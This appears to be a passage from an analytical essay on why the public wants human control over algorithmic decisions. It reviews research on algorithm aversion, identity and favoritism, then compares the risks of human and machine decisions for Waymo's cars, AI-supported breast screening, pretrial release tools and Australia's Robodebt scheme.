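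Most experiments stop soon after the error, while people who work with a program see it succeed and fail for months. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, participants predicted in each of 40 rounds whether a share price would rise or fall. They received feedback and money along the way, and their aversion declined with experience. One reason to expect this is that repeated feedback corrects overconfidence. Someone who has wrongly predicted a share price's direction 15 times has less reason to think they can do better than the computer.

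An explanation after the error may also help. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) found that 189 people initially favored an algorithmic financial adviser over a human one. They then followed 294 people through three rounds of advice from an AI. A single inaccurate recommendation sharply reduced trust, and an explanation afterwards restored it, in some cases above its starting level. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation.

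The second experiment measured trust only in an AI, so it doesn't show whether people would have forgiven a human sooner. The recovery in trust is also not entirely desirable, since an adviser that has just been wrong has given people little reason to trust it more than before.

### Errors that a whole public sees

In the laboratory, participants see a sample of forecasts and can compare good ones with bad ones, but the public usually hears about an algorithm when it goes wrong or does spectacularly well. After the statistician Nate Silver's model correctly called the 2012 US presidential result in all 50 states, journalists celebrated it as a triumph for statistics, as Dietvorst and colleagues recount. In 2016 he gave Hillary Clinton a 70% chance of winning, and many people turned on him when she lost. Simmons pointed out to Knowledge at Wharton that something with a 30% chance happens 30%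 of the time. A single miss like this is weak evidence against a model, and Silver's success in 2012 did little to show that his was infallible.

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving taxi project struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed, but had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian and was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

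In late 2017, a few months before the accident, 63% of US drivers told the American Automobile Association (AAA) that they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In April 2018, 73% said so. The accident probably contributed to this increase, but the surveys can't isolate its effect. Five days after Herzberg's death, another widely reported crash killed a Tesla driver in California and involved the car's driver-assistance system.

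The accident looks less like a turning point in the longer series. In early 2017, before either crash, 78% of drivers said they were afraid, so the 2018 increase only partly reversed a recent fall. Fear rose more than it had in 2018 between AAA's 2022 survey and early 2023, from 55% to 68%, without an accident as prominent as the one in Tempe. By early 2025 it had fallen to 61%, and 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle. The unease about AI taxis in the CBS News poll suggests that many Americans still had doubts in March 2026.

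Fear of riding in a driverless car doesn't show which form of human control people want, if any. The Tempe car already had a human at the wheel, so the accident didn't clearly support putting one there.

### Who gets the blame when control is shared

The Safety Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the Tempe crash and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Arizona prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

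The public seems to divide blame in a similar way. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had two drivers, one driving and the other able to step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human.

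The program judged harshly in the admissions experiment worked alone, whereas in a shared car people can blame the human instead. This may explain why the two results look inconsistent. People may think a driver who could have braked and did not is more to blame than software that misread the road, because only the driver could have known better.

Awad and colleagues warn that the public may therefore react too weakly to faults in automated cars. When a human is in control, an algorithm's error can be harder to recognize as the algorithm's. If city officials hear after every crash that the safety driver was distracted, they may replace the driver and leave the software alone. The same could happen in a benefits office where a caseworker signs each refusal. Demand for human control would then be a poor signal of danger, because the public would underestimate the machine's share of the harm.

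### How much one crash should change an estimate

A strong reaction to one error is not always a mistake. How far an error should change someone's mind depends on how much they knew before. Suppose engineers expect a new robotaxi to have 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles, and are about as sure of this as if they had seen one crash in 10 million miles. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, a standard way to update the estimate, in crashes per million miles, is

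(1 + crashes so far) / (10 + millions of miles driven so far).

The table shows what one more crash does to it. The figures are crashes per 100 million miles.

| Miles driven | Earlier crashes | Estimate before the crash | Estimate after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | 9.1 | 18.2 |
| 100 million | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 million | 10 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

After one million miles, a crash adds 9.1 to the estimate. After 100 million miles, it adds only 0.9, regardless of what happened before. A first crash doubles the estimate at either distance, but doubling a very low rate still leaves it low. If human drivers had 15 serious crashes per 100 million miles, the crash after one million miles would make the robotaxi look worse than a human driver, but neither crash after 100 million miles would. The same news story could justify alarm or little concern, depending on robotaxis' actual crash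 rates, which have to be measured.

The calculation assumes that crashes happen at random at a steady rate, but an investigation can reveal a systematic flaw. WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, suggests that people who think of algorithms as simple, fixed rules may take an error as evidence that the rule is bad, while they can explain a human error in more nuanced ways. This inference is often reasonable for identical copies of a program. Software that makes no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk has the same flaw in every car that runs it, whereas a driver in Tempe who fails to notice a pedestrian because he is tired reveals little about drivers in Phoenix.

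Suppose 10,000 cars run the same software, and it misreads a type of road marking that each car encounters once a month. That creates 10,000 dangerous moments a month, compared with one if a single human driver misunderstands the marking. If the fault arrived with last week's update, the cars' past record may offer little reassurance, because most of the 100 million miles in the table were driven with software that didn't have it. A regulator would have good reason to halt the whole fleet after one crash until the company finds the cause, even if the average crash rate has barely changed.

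Once engineers fix a shared fault in the software, they can install the fix in all 10,000 cars, whereas a driver who learns from a crash improves only his own driving. Human drivers also share weaknesses, such as fatigue and distraction, that an update can't fix. A serious fault in a program is therefore a good reason to stop using it until it is repaired, but whether people should take over permanently depends on how often they would crash in its place.

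## Testing whether identity shapes the demand

Two people who know the same error rates can still disagree about whether a human should be in control, and identity is one possible reason. Identity covers several different things, and each needs its own test. A keen cook may be too proud of her skill to let a machine cook for her. Voters may adopt their party's view of AI. A job applicant may want a manager to decide because he expects the manager to like him.

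### Credit for one's own work

In *Man Versus Machine* (2018), Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni proposed that people who identify strongly with an activity resist automation that takes away their credit for the result. They tested this in six studies of driving, cycling, baking, fishing and cooking.

In one study, 305 Americans imagined that a friend had suggested going fishing. All read that they had fished with their father as children. Half also read that they still considered themselves recreational fishermen, and that fishing was an important part of who they were even though they weren't very good at it. Everyone could borrow either an ordinary rod or one that hooks the fish automatically. The automatic rod appealed to 45% of those with the fishing identity and 61% of the others. Participants generally believed it would catch more fish, so doubts about its performance don't explain the gap.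 Those with the fishing identity cared more about catching fish through their own skill, which statistically accounted for part of the difference.

In another study, 200 Americans imagined being keen cyclists buying a new bike, who could add a pedal-assist battery for free. When the bike was for weekend rides, 57% took the battery, and when it was for commuting, 80% did. So even people who identify strongly with an activity may welcome automation when they do it for another reason. But the commuters also read that they wanted to save time, which a battery helps with. The study also didn't include casual cyclists, who might show the same difference. The fishing study is better evidence because both groups chose between the same rods for the same trip.

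The objection is to losing the skilled part of the work, not to machines in general. Leung and colleagues found that people who imagined being keen bakers were less willing than others to borrow a machine that bakes a whole loaf, but about as willing to borrow one that only kneads the dough.

This kind of identity is more relevant to people who make decisions than to people affected by those decisions. A judge who takes pride in her sentencing may resist a program that recommends sentences because she could lose credit for the work, a reason the defendant doesn't have.

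### Party and ideology

Human control has support in both US parties. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans called it an extremely or very important priority for the government. But 76% of Democrats believed AI is developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. The parties may also want different forms of human control.

In five survey experiments reported in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) found that more conservative people were less comfortable with AI and trusted it less, because they saw it as riskier. If this distrust came from a lasting conservative sensitivity to risk, Republicans should still be more skeptical of AI than Democrats.

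In health care, they no longer are. For *Trends in perception of generative AI in healthcare*, Rader, Gertz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,130 US adults in May 2023 and a separate sample of 3,088 in November 2025. The table shows the change in opinion in percentage points. Each party includes people who lean toward it.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is better than clinicians at diagnosis | −0.1 | +10.3 |
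| AI is better at avoiding bias | −10.1 | +7.1 |
| Comfortable with primary care led by AI | −9.0 | +5.3 |
| Comfortable with therapy led by AI | −5.4 | +4.8 |

Democrats had the more favorable view in 2023, but Republicans did in 2025. Comfort with AI-led care barely changed in the population as a whole. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024, between the two surveys, and found no clear relationship between party and views on AI. This would fit a gap that was closing before it reversed, but the study asked different questions and adjusted for trust in science and other beliefs that may themselves depend on party.

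A change in AI's actual risk can't easily explain why the parties moved in opposite directions, since Democrats and Republicans use the same medical software. Rader and colleagues worry that political identity may come to matter more than clinical evidence. The shift may also reflect changes in who belonged to each party or who answered each survey. Either way, a health ministry should be careful about basing a lasting rule on one year's poll, because the groups that object to AI can change within three years.

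### Race, gender, age and country

The findings on race are inconsistent. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, asked Americans to choose between a specialist doctor and a clinic where AI makes the diagnosis. Black respondents chose the AI clinic less often than White respondents did, and Native Americans chose it more often. Palm and colleagues found no difference by race, but they compared White respondents with everyone else, so opposite tendencies among other groups could have canceled out. They also cite research by Schiff and colleagues in which Black and White respondents trusted predictive policing about equally.

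Racial differences in concern also depend on what the AI is used for. Beets, Newman and colleagues (2023) report in *Surveying Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that 40% of Black Americans and 30% of White Americans were concerned or very concerned that AI would worsen discrimination based on health risks. When surveys asked about AI in mental health, White Americans were more concerned. In *Differing perspectives on artificial intelligence in mental healthcare among patients*, a survey of 500 people, about 60% of Black and Asian participants thought AI would improve mental health care, compared with 47% of White participants, but Black and Asian participants were also more likely to be very concerned about misdiagnosis. Only 66 participants were Black and 25 were Asian, so these figures are imprecise.

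Some differences between groups in their demand for human control may reflect differences in risk. If a program misses more illness in Black patients than in White patients, a Black patient may be safer with a doctor even if the program is more accurate on average. Her demand for a doctor would then track her own risk. But doctors can be biased too, so the program could still be safer for her. To find out which is safer, a hospital has to measure the error rates of both doctors and the program separately for each group.

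People may also care about whom an algorithm favors. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,193 participants, on algorithms that help companies choose whom to interview or help courts decide on bail. Whatever their politics or race, participants approved of an algorithm that treated everyone equally and condemned one that favored historically privileged groups. They disagreed about one that favored groups that have historically faced discrimination. In hiring, liberals liked it as much as the equal algorithm, while conservatives disliked it as much as the discriminatory one. In bail decisions, the same split appeared between racial minorities and the racial majority. People might disagree in the same way about a human who followed these policies, so the disagreements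 are not necessarily about machines.

Gender has a small but more consistent effect. Palm and colleagues found that women were more concerned about AI than men and less supportive of its development, by roughly 0.3 points on seven-point scales. The evidence on age is mixed. Older people were less likely to choose the AI clinic in early 2021. But Rader and colleagues found that comfort with AI-led primary care fell by 8 percentage points among adults under 35 between 2023 and 2025, even though their awareness of the technology had risen sharply.

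Little of this research compares countries. A survey in Wales, *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, found no significant differences in attitude by sex, ethnicity or age, and most respondents wanted patients to be able to refuse AI in their care. These results could differ from the American ones because of the country, the questions or the people who answered. A government would have to ask the same questions abroad to learn whether its public is unusual.

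### A decider who is for or against you

Someone who applies for a job or a loan may care less about the average error rate than about their own chances. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying to two companies, one where a human resources manager decides and one where AI does. Of these participants, 76.7% chose the manager. Yet they rated the AI as more impartial, at 4.2 on a scale from −10 (the human) to +10 (the AI). They also thought the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job, and one explained that a machine "doesn’t take into account my charm."

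The researchers next told 369 people that the human preferred certain kinds of people, while the AI ignored characteristics such as age and gender. Participants chose between the two for decisions about hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. When the human's bias was in their favor, they chose the human 63% of the time. This fell to 37% when they didn't know which way the bias would go, and to 19% when it was against them.

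A third experiment was less explicit about the bias. It asked 318 people to imagine being a store manager applying for a new job, and told half that others in their industry respected them and half that others looked down on them. Of those told they were respected, 19.3% preferred an AI interviewer, compared with 41.4% of those told they were looked down on. Most people in both groups therefore still wanted a human. The preference for humans seems to weaken when people fear prejudice, but it reverses only when the bias is clear and the machine is guaranteed to be impartial, which real agencies can rarely promise.

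These choices can be sensible for the applicant without tracking actual risk. If a manager's favoritism gets one person a job, someone better qualified may lose it. The favored applicant has a reason to demand a human decision-maker, even though having one doesn't improve the decisions. Claudy and colleagues suggest that people with social advantages may therefore be the most reluctant to hand decisions to AI.

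People's views also depend on whether the decision went their way. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 participants, in which people considered AI fairer than a human when the decision was unfavorable. In the first, 177 students in Asia imagined a dispute with another intern over a project and a job offer. Those who lost rated the AI 0.72 points fairer than a human resources manager on a seven-point scale, while those who won rated the two about equally. The result was similar among 421 US adults who imagined a dispute over a bonus. A later experiment suggested that the AI seemed fairer because people saw it as unemotional.

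Bad news improves the algorithm's standing relative to the human's both in Choi and Chao's results and in earlier research they discuss. In the earlier research, applicants reacted better to acceptance by a human than by an algorithm, and about equally to rejection by either. To explain why their results otherwise differ, Choi and Chao suggest that those applicants hoped to gain something, while their own participants feared losing something they had. This is not entirely convincing, since a bonus is also a gain.

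This pattern could mislead an agency that judges a program by the number of complaints. If people accept an automated refusal more readily because it seems impartial, they may leave more of its mistakes unchallenged. To test whether a warning would help, Choi and Chao told some participants that AI can learn human biases. Their figures imply that the AI's fairness advantage over the manager fell from about 0.3 points to about 0.15, but a change this small could be due to chance.

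### Cadets and the machine's advice

Professionals might respond differently from the public because of their training or because they identify with their work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public group had attended university and were no older than 25.

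Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did this ten times, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. But the two groups rejected correct AI advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public.

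Taken at face value, this means training can teach people to resist bad advice without making them more willing to accept good advice. The rejection rates are difficult to interpret, though. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 easier trials with AI advice. The reported rates are shares of 516 trials, nearly the full number, so they seem to include trials in which cadets identified the aircraft correctly, learned that the AI agreed, and kept their answer, which isn't a rejection of the AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

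The study also can't establish that training made the cadets better at resisting wrong advice. They were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to follow advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the public had done the task in 2022, three years before the cadets. To isolate the effect of training, the academy would have to train a random half of its cadets before the test.

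Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was human or AI made no clear difference. This suggests that future officers can care more about evidence of performance than about whether advice comes from a person.

### Comparing identity with task and performance

Robertson and colleagues tested several of these influences in one experiment, using answers from 2,472 people in early 2021. Of the Americans surveyed, 47% chose the AI clinic over the specialist. The table uses the reported odds ratios to show roughly what that share would become under each influence.

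| Influence | Odds ratio | Approximate share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| The family doctor says AI is proven more accurate | 1.48 | 57% |
| The AI clinic has counselors who listen to the patient | 1.27 | 53% |
| The patient is Native American, not White | 1.37 | 55% |
| The patient is Black, not White | 0.73 | 39% |
| The patient is politically conservative | 0.65 | 37% |
| Religion is important to the patient | 0.64 | 36% |

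The share was lower among conservatives by about as much as proof of better accuracy raised it. Whether the patient might have leukemia or only a sleep disorder made no significant difference. The researchers assigned the information about accuracy at random, but they couldn't assign politics or race, so the differences between political and racial groups may have other causes. Opinion in the two parties has changed since the study, so the political difference may have changed too.

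A person's relation to the decider can matter much more. In the experiment with biased humans, reversing the direction of the bias changed the share choosing the human by 44 percentage points. The kind of task can also have a large effect. Describing stock prices as a matter of intuition roughly halved people's reliance on an algorithm. These experiments measured different things, so they don't provide a ranking, but they give little reason to think group identity usually outweighs everything else.

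An analyst can test whether identity shapes the demand by varying decision-makers' performance and comparing how groups respond. The design in Bansak and Paulson (2024), *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, suits this test. Respondents saw pairs of decision-makers for loans or pretrial release, chose one from each pair, and rated how well each performed. If two groups give the same ratings but make different choices, something other than perceived performance explains the difference.

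Suppose a health department asks 800 Democrats and 800 Republicans whether a doctor or a program should read their scans. Half of each group is told that the two are equally accurate, and the other half that the program misses half as many tumors as the doctor. The invented figures below show the share who chose the doctor.

| | Equally accurate | Program misses half as many |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 70% | 50% |
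| Republicans | 60% | 40% |

Here party makes a difference of 10 percentage points, accuracy makes a difference of 20, and both parties respond to accuracy equally. If the Democrats' share had fallen only to 65%, better performance would have widened the gap between the parties. The department would need a large sample to be sure whether the parties respond differently. With 400 people in each cell, the margin of error is about 5 points for the overall effect of accuracy, but about 10 for the difference between the parties' responses.

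Other kinds of identity need additional questions. The department can tell a random half of respondents that the doctor tends to take patients like them less seriously. If it surveys radiologists, it can ask how much they identify with reading scans, preferably months before the survey about the program. Leung and colleagues left a similar gap between asking drivers how much they identified with driving and what kind of transmission their cars had. If the department knows how often the program and the doctors miss tumors in each racial group, it should tell respondents, because a preference that looks like group loyalty may disappear once people know the risk to patients like themselves.

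## Estimating the risk when a human or a machine decides

A hospital can tell patients the risk only after somebody has measured it, for the doctors as well as for the program.

### Making the comparison

The procedure has five steps.

1. List the harms, including those that leave no record. A robotaxi can block an ambulance without crashing.
2. Measure the human baseline for each harm.
3. Measure how often the machine causes each harm, on the same cases or on cases as similar as possible.
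4. Multiply each difference by the severity of the harm and add up the results.
5. Work out how uncertain the total is.

If humans cause a harm with probability h, the machine causes it with probability m, and its severity is s, the fourth step is

R(human) − R(machine) = (h₁ − m₁)s₁ + (h₂ − m₂)s₂ + … + (hₙ − mₙ)sₙ

A positive total means the machine is safer. Finally, the analyst recalculates the total across the plausible range of each number, including the severities, which people will dispute. If the total is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, the analyst can't tell from the data which option is safer.

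### What can distort it

A machine can look better than it is if it handles easier cases. Suppose doctors misread 0.8% of easy scans and 8% of hard ones, while a program misreads 1% and 10%. The program is worse at both. But if 90% of its scans are easy, its overall error rate is 1.9%, compared with 4.4% for doctors whose scans are half easy and half hard.

An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose officers wrongly refuse 5% of eligible benefit claims, both from people with steady jobs and from people with irregular work. A program wrongly refuses 2% of eligible claimants with steady jobs and 22% of those with irregular work. If one eligible claimant in ten has irregular work, the program's average error rate is 4%, lower than the officers' 5%. But the program is more than four times as likely as an officer to wrongly refuse a claimant with irregular work.

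Risk is also hard to estimate when one fault can cause many failures at once. Suppose 100 benefit offices each have a 1% chance per year of a blunder that harms 1,000 claimants, while a single program serving all their claimants would have a 1% chance per year of a blunder that harms 100,000. The expected number of victims is 1,000 a year in both cases. But at least one office would blunder in about 63% of years, so people would learn how common blunders are. The program could easily run for decades without a blunder, so people could learn very little about its risk from five good years.

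A court finds out whether a defendant it released came back for trial, but not whether a defendant it jailed would have done so. Suppose judges release young men only if a parent is in the courtroom, and the court's database doesn't record whether a parent was there. A program trained on the released defendants will rate young men in general as low risk.

Finally, developers run many of the studies of their own products, and they can choose the benchmark, the harms to count and the date of publication. Sometimes they also choose whether a comparison is possible. Of the companies that operate driverless cars in the United States, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, and a company with a poor record would have less reason to do so.

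### Self-driving cars

The best evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Its taxis crash less often per mile than human drivers, and injure people much less often, in the areas where they operate.

In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which reviews this work, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

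In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US insurers, published an outside check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo with human drivers in the same areas and years. The main difficulty was that the two groups report different kinds of incidents. Drivers don't report about half of all crashes, while until 2025 companies had to report even a car scraping its underside when entering a parking lot. The researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

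IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that only 22% of 736 crashes were ones a reasonable person would report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles, which was 68% below the human rate. Allowing only for chance in a count of 64, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. Since people fail to report many crashes that a reasonable person would report, the study probably underestimates the human rate and therefore Waymo's advantage.

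Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven little there. The comparison matches areas and years but not streets or hours of the day, so some of the overall difference could come from Waymo driving in easier conditions.

Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. But Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower, so these collisions make up almost twice as large a share of its crashes as of human drivers' crashes (0.60 / 0.32 ≈ 1.9). Someone who sees only a list of Waymo's crashes might wrongly conclude that driverless cars are rear-ended more often than human-driven ones.

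Waymo's own newest figures, reported by Loupia (2026) in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, calculate that human drivers would have had 841 more crashes with injuries over 271 million miles than its driverless cars did. The company also reports a 95% reduction in the most serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The injury estimate is based on many crashes, but the estimate for serious crashes is based on few. In an update through March 2026, EVwire reports, Waymo counted 45 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths in 220 million miles, a reduction of 94%. This implies about 48 such crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo. With so few Waymo crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%.

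Deaths are rarer still, at roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles for US drivers. At that rate, the 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed study would produce about 0.7 deaths, and average human drivers would have an even chance of covering that distance without any. Over 271 million miles, the expected number is 3.3 at the human rate and 1.6 if Waymo halved it, a difference too small to detect reliably from a single count. The comparison also depends on which deaths are counted. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The data therefore can't yet establish how many lives driverless cars save per mile, although the fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely.

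The average driver is also a fairly easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance data over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars with modern safety features. Better cars therefore explain little of the gap. It is less clear how Waymo compares with sober, rested professional drivers.

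None of this applies to self-driving cars in general. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their mileage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tried to estimate a rate for the industry by dividing the reports in a public incident database by the miles that companies drove in California. It arrived at 1.67 incidents per million miles. According to the paper, this rate isn't comparable to the human drivers' rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, because the incident reports include near misses and come from several places, while the miles come only from California.

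Some driving software is more dangerous than a human driver. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system called Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track in Michigan. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver, and demonstrated only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested.

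Crash rates also leave out other harms. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) mentions Waymo cars that parked in bike lanes, passed school buses and blocked emergency vehicles. A city that wants to include these in its comparison would need to know how often human drivers do the same.

### Breast screening

For breast cancer screening, the best evidence concerns radiologists who work with AI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to either this double reading or screening with AI support. In the AI group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, a program sorted the scans into those needing one radiologist and those needing two, and also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

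The trial's main measure was interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. This is a better test than the number of cancers found at screening, because some of those grow too slowly to ever hurt the patient. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 of every 1,000 screened without it (HealthDay, 2026).

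ecancer presents this as a 12% reduction, which is accurate for the women in the trial but says too much about what AI does. The rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. A gap of 11 could easily be luck, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had designed the trial to test whether AI support was worse than double reading by more than a margin they set in advance, and they could rule that out. AI support also didn't produce more false alarms, and it reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

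So a health service that already has two radiologists read each scan can adopt this arrangement without missing many more cancers, and may well miss fewer. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each scan, so the Swedish result doesn't show how large the benefit would be there.

The trial tested one AI system in one country. The researchers didn't record the women's race or ethnicity, so the trial can't show whether the system misses more cancers in some racial or ethnic groups. Two years is also too short to measure deaths from breast cancer. When the findings came out, AuntMinnie described MASAI as the only randomized trial of AI-supported screening to have reported results.

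A radiologist read every scan in both groups, so the trial provides no estimate of the risk if AI read mammograms alone. A politician would therefore be wrong to cite it as proof that AI can replace radiologists.

### Releasing defendants before trial

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. An algorithm can probably predict missed court dates better than many judges do, but the evidence doesn't show whether the programs courts actually use would make safer decisions.

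The modern research begins with *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). The researchers used the records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court. New York law required judges to consider this risk when deciding on release.

To deal with the outcomes that nobody could observe, the researchers relied on the fact that chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets, and that some judges are more lenient than others. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 14 of them miss court. The algorithm then chooses the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. Because the lenient judge released the other 80, court records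 show how they behaved. If 11 of them missed court, the algorithm did better than the strict judge with the same number of people in jail.

The method can test an algorithm's decisions to jail defendants whom a judge released, but not its decisions to release defendants whom a judge jailed, because no one can observe how they would have behaved if released. To evaluate a complete policy, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have acted like released defendants with similar records. They then checked how much their results depended on that assumption.

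| Policy | Main estimate | Most pessimistic assumption about jailed defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Jail as many people as the judges did | 24.7% fewer missed court dates | 14.4% fewer |
| Allow as many missed court dates as the judges did | 41.9% fewer people in jail | 18.5% fewer |

The simulated policies could also reduce racial disparities in jailing. The gains are large even at the pessimistic end, but no court had let the algorithm make its decisions, and defendants, lawyers and police might have behaved differently if one had.

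Later work supports the claim that judges make avoidable mistakes. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic errors in predicting defendants' behavior. But *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) found that an algorithm could treat defendants unequally even without using race as an input. In the paper's New York data, the algorithm recommended release more often for White defendants than for Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or commit a new crime. An algorithm can therefore be unfair even if it treats defendants more equally than judges do.

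The result was less favorable for a simpler tool that courts actually use. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) estimated from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that replacing the judge with a risk score would have made cash bail decisions less accurate. The New York algorithm learned from hundreds of thousands of cases, whereas the Wisconsin score adds up points for nine facts about the defendant. The judges also differed, so a court can't assume that either result applies to its own program and judges.

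Even perfect predictions would not determine how heavily to weigh each harm. A policy that jails fewer people but leads to more missed hearings is safer only if a missed hearing is a small enough harm compared with weeks in jail for someone who would have returned to court. The comparison changes if the risk is that a released person commits a violent crime.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a crude automated rule that was clearly more dangerous than a competent officer. The government used the scheme to recover welfare payments that it believed people should not have received, going back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

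The rule took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. A student might earn A$2,000 every two weeks in a full-time job for half the year, then study for the other half with no income and claim benefits. Her yearly income is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 two-week periods. She therefore appears to have earned A$1,000 in every period for which she correctly reported no income, and the scheme requires her to repay benefits she was entitled to.

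The rule worked well for people who earned the same wage all year, so a test on full-time workers alone would have found almost no errors. The errors fell on people with irregular income. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, explained in The Conversation that the rule suited students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Because the scheme applied the same rule to everyone, one fault affected people across the country. The Senate report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for a total of almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

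Robodebt caused more than financial harm. The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), heard evidence about people who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted its verdict that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

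These figures don't give an exact difference in risk, because some of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts may still have owed money, and there is no comparable error rate for officers who checked income by hand. But an officer checking the student's payslips would have seen that she earned nothing while claiming. A more precise baseline would hardly change the conclusion.

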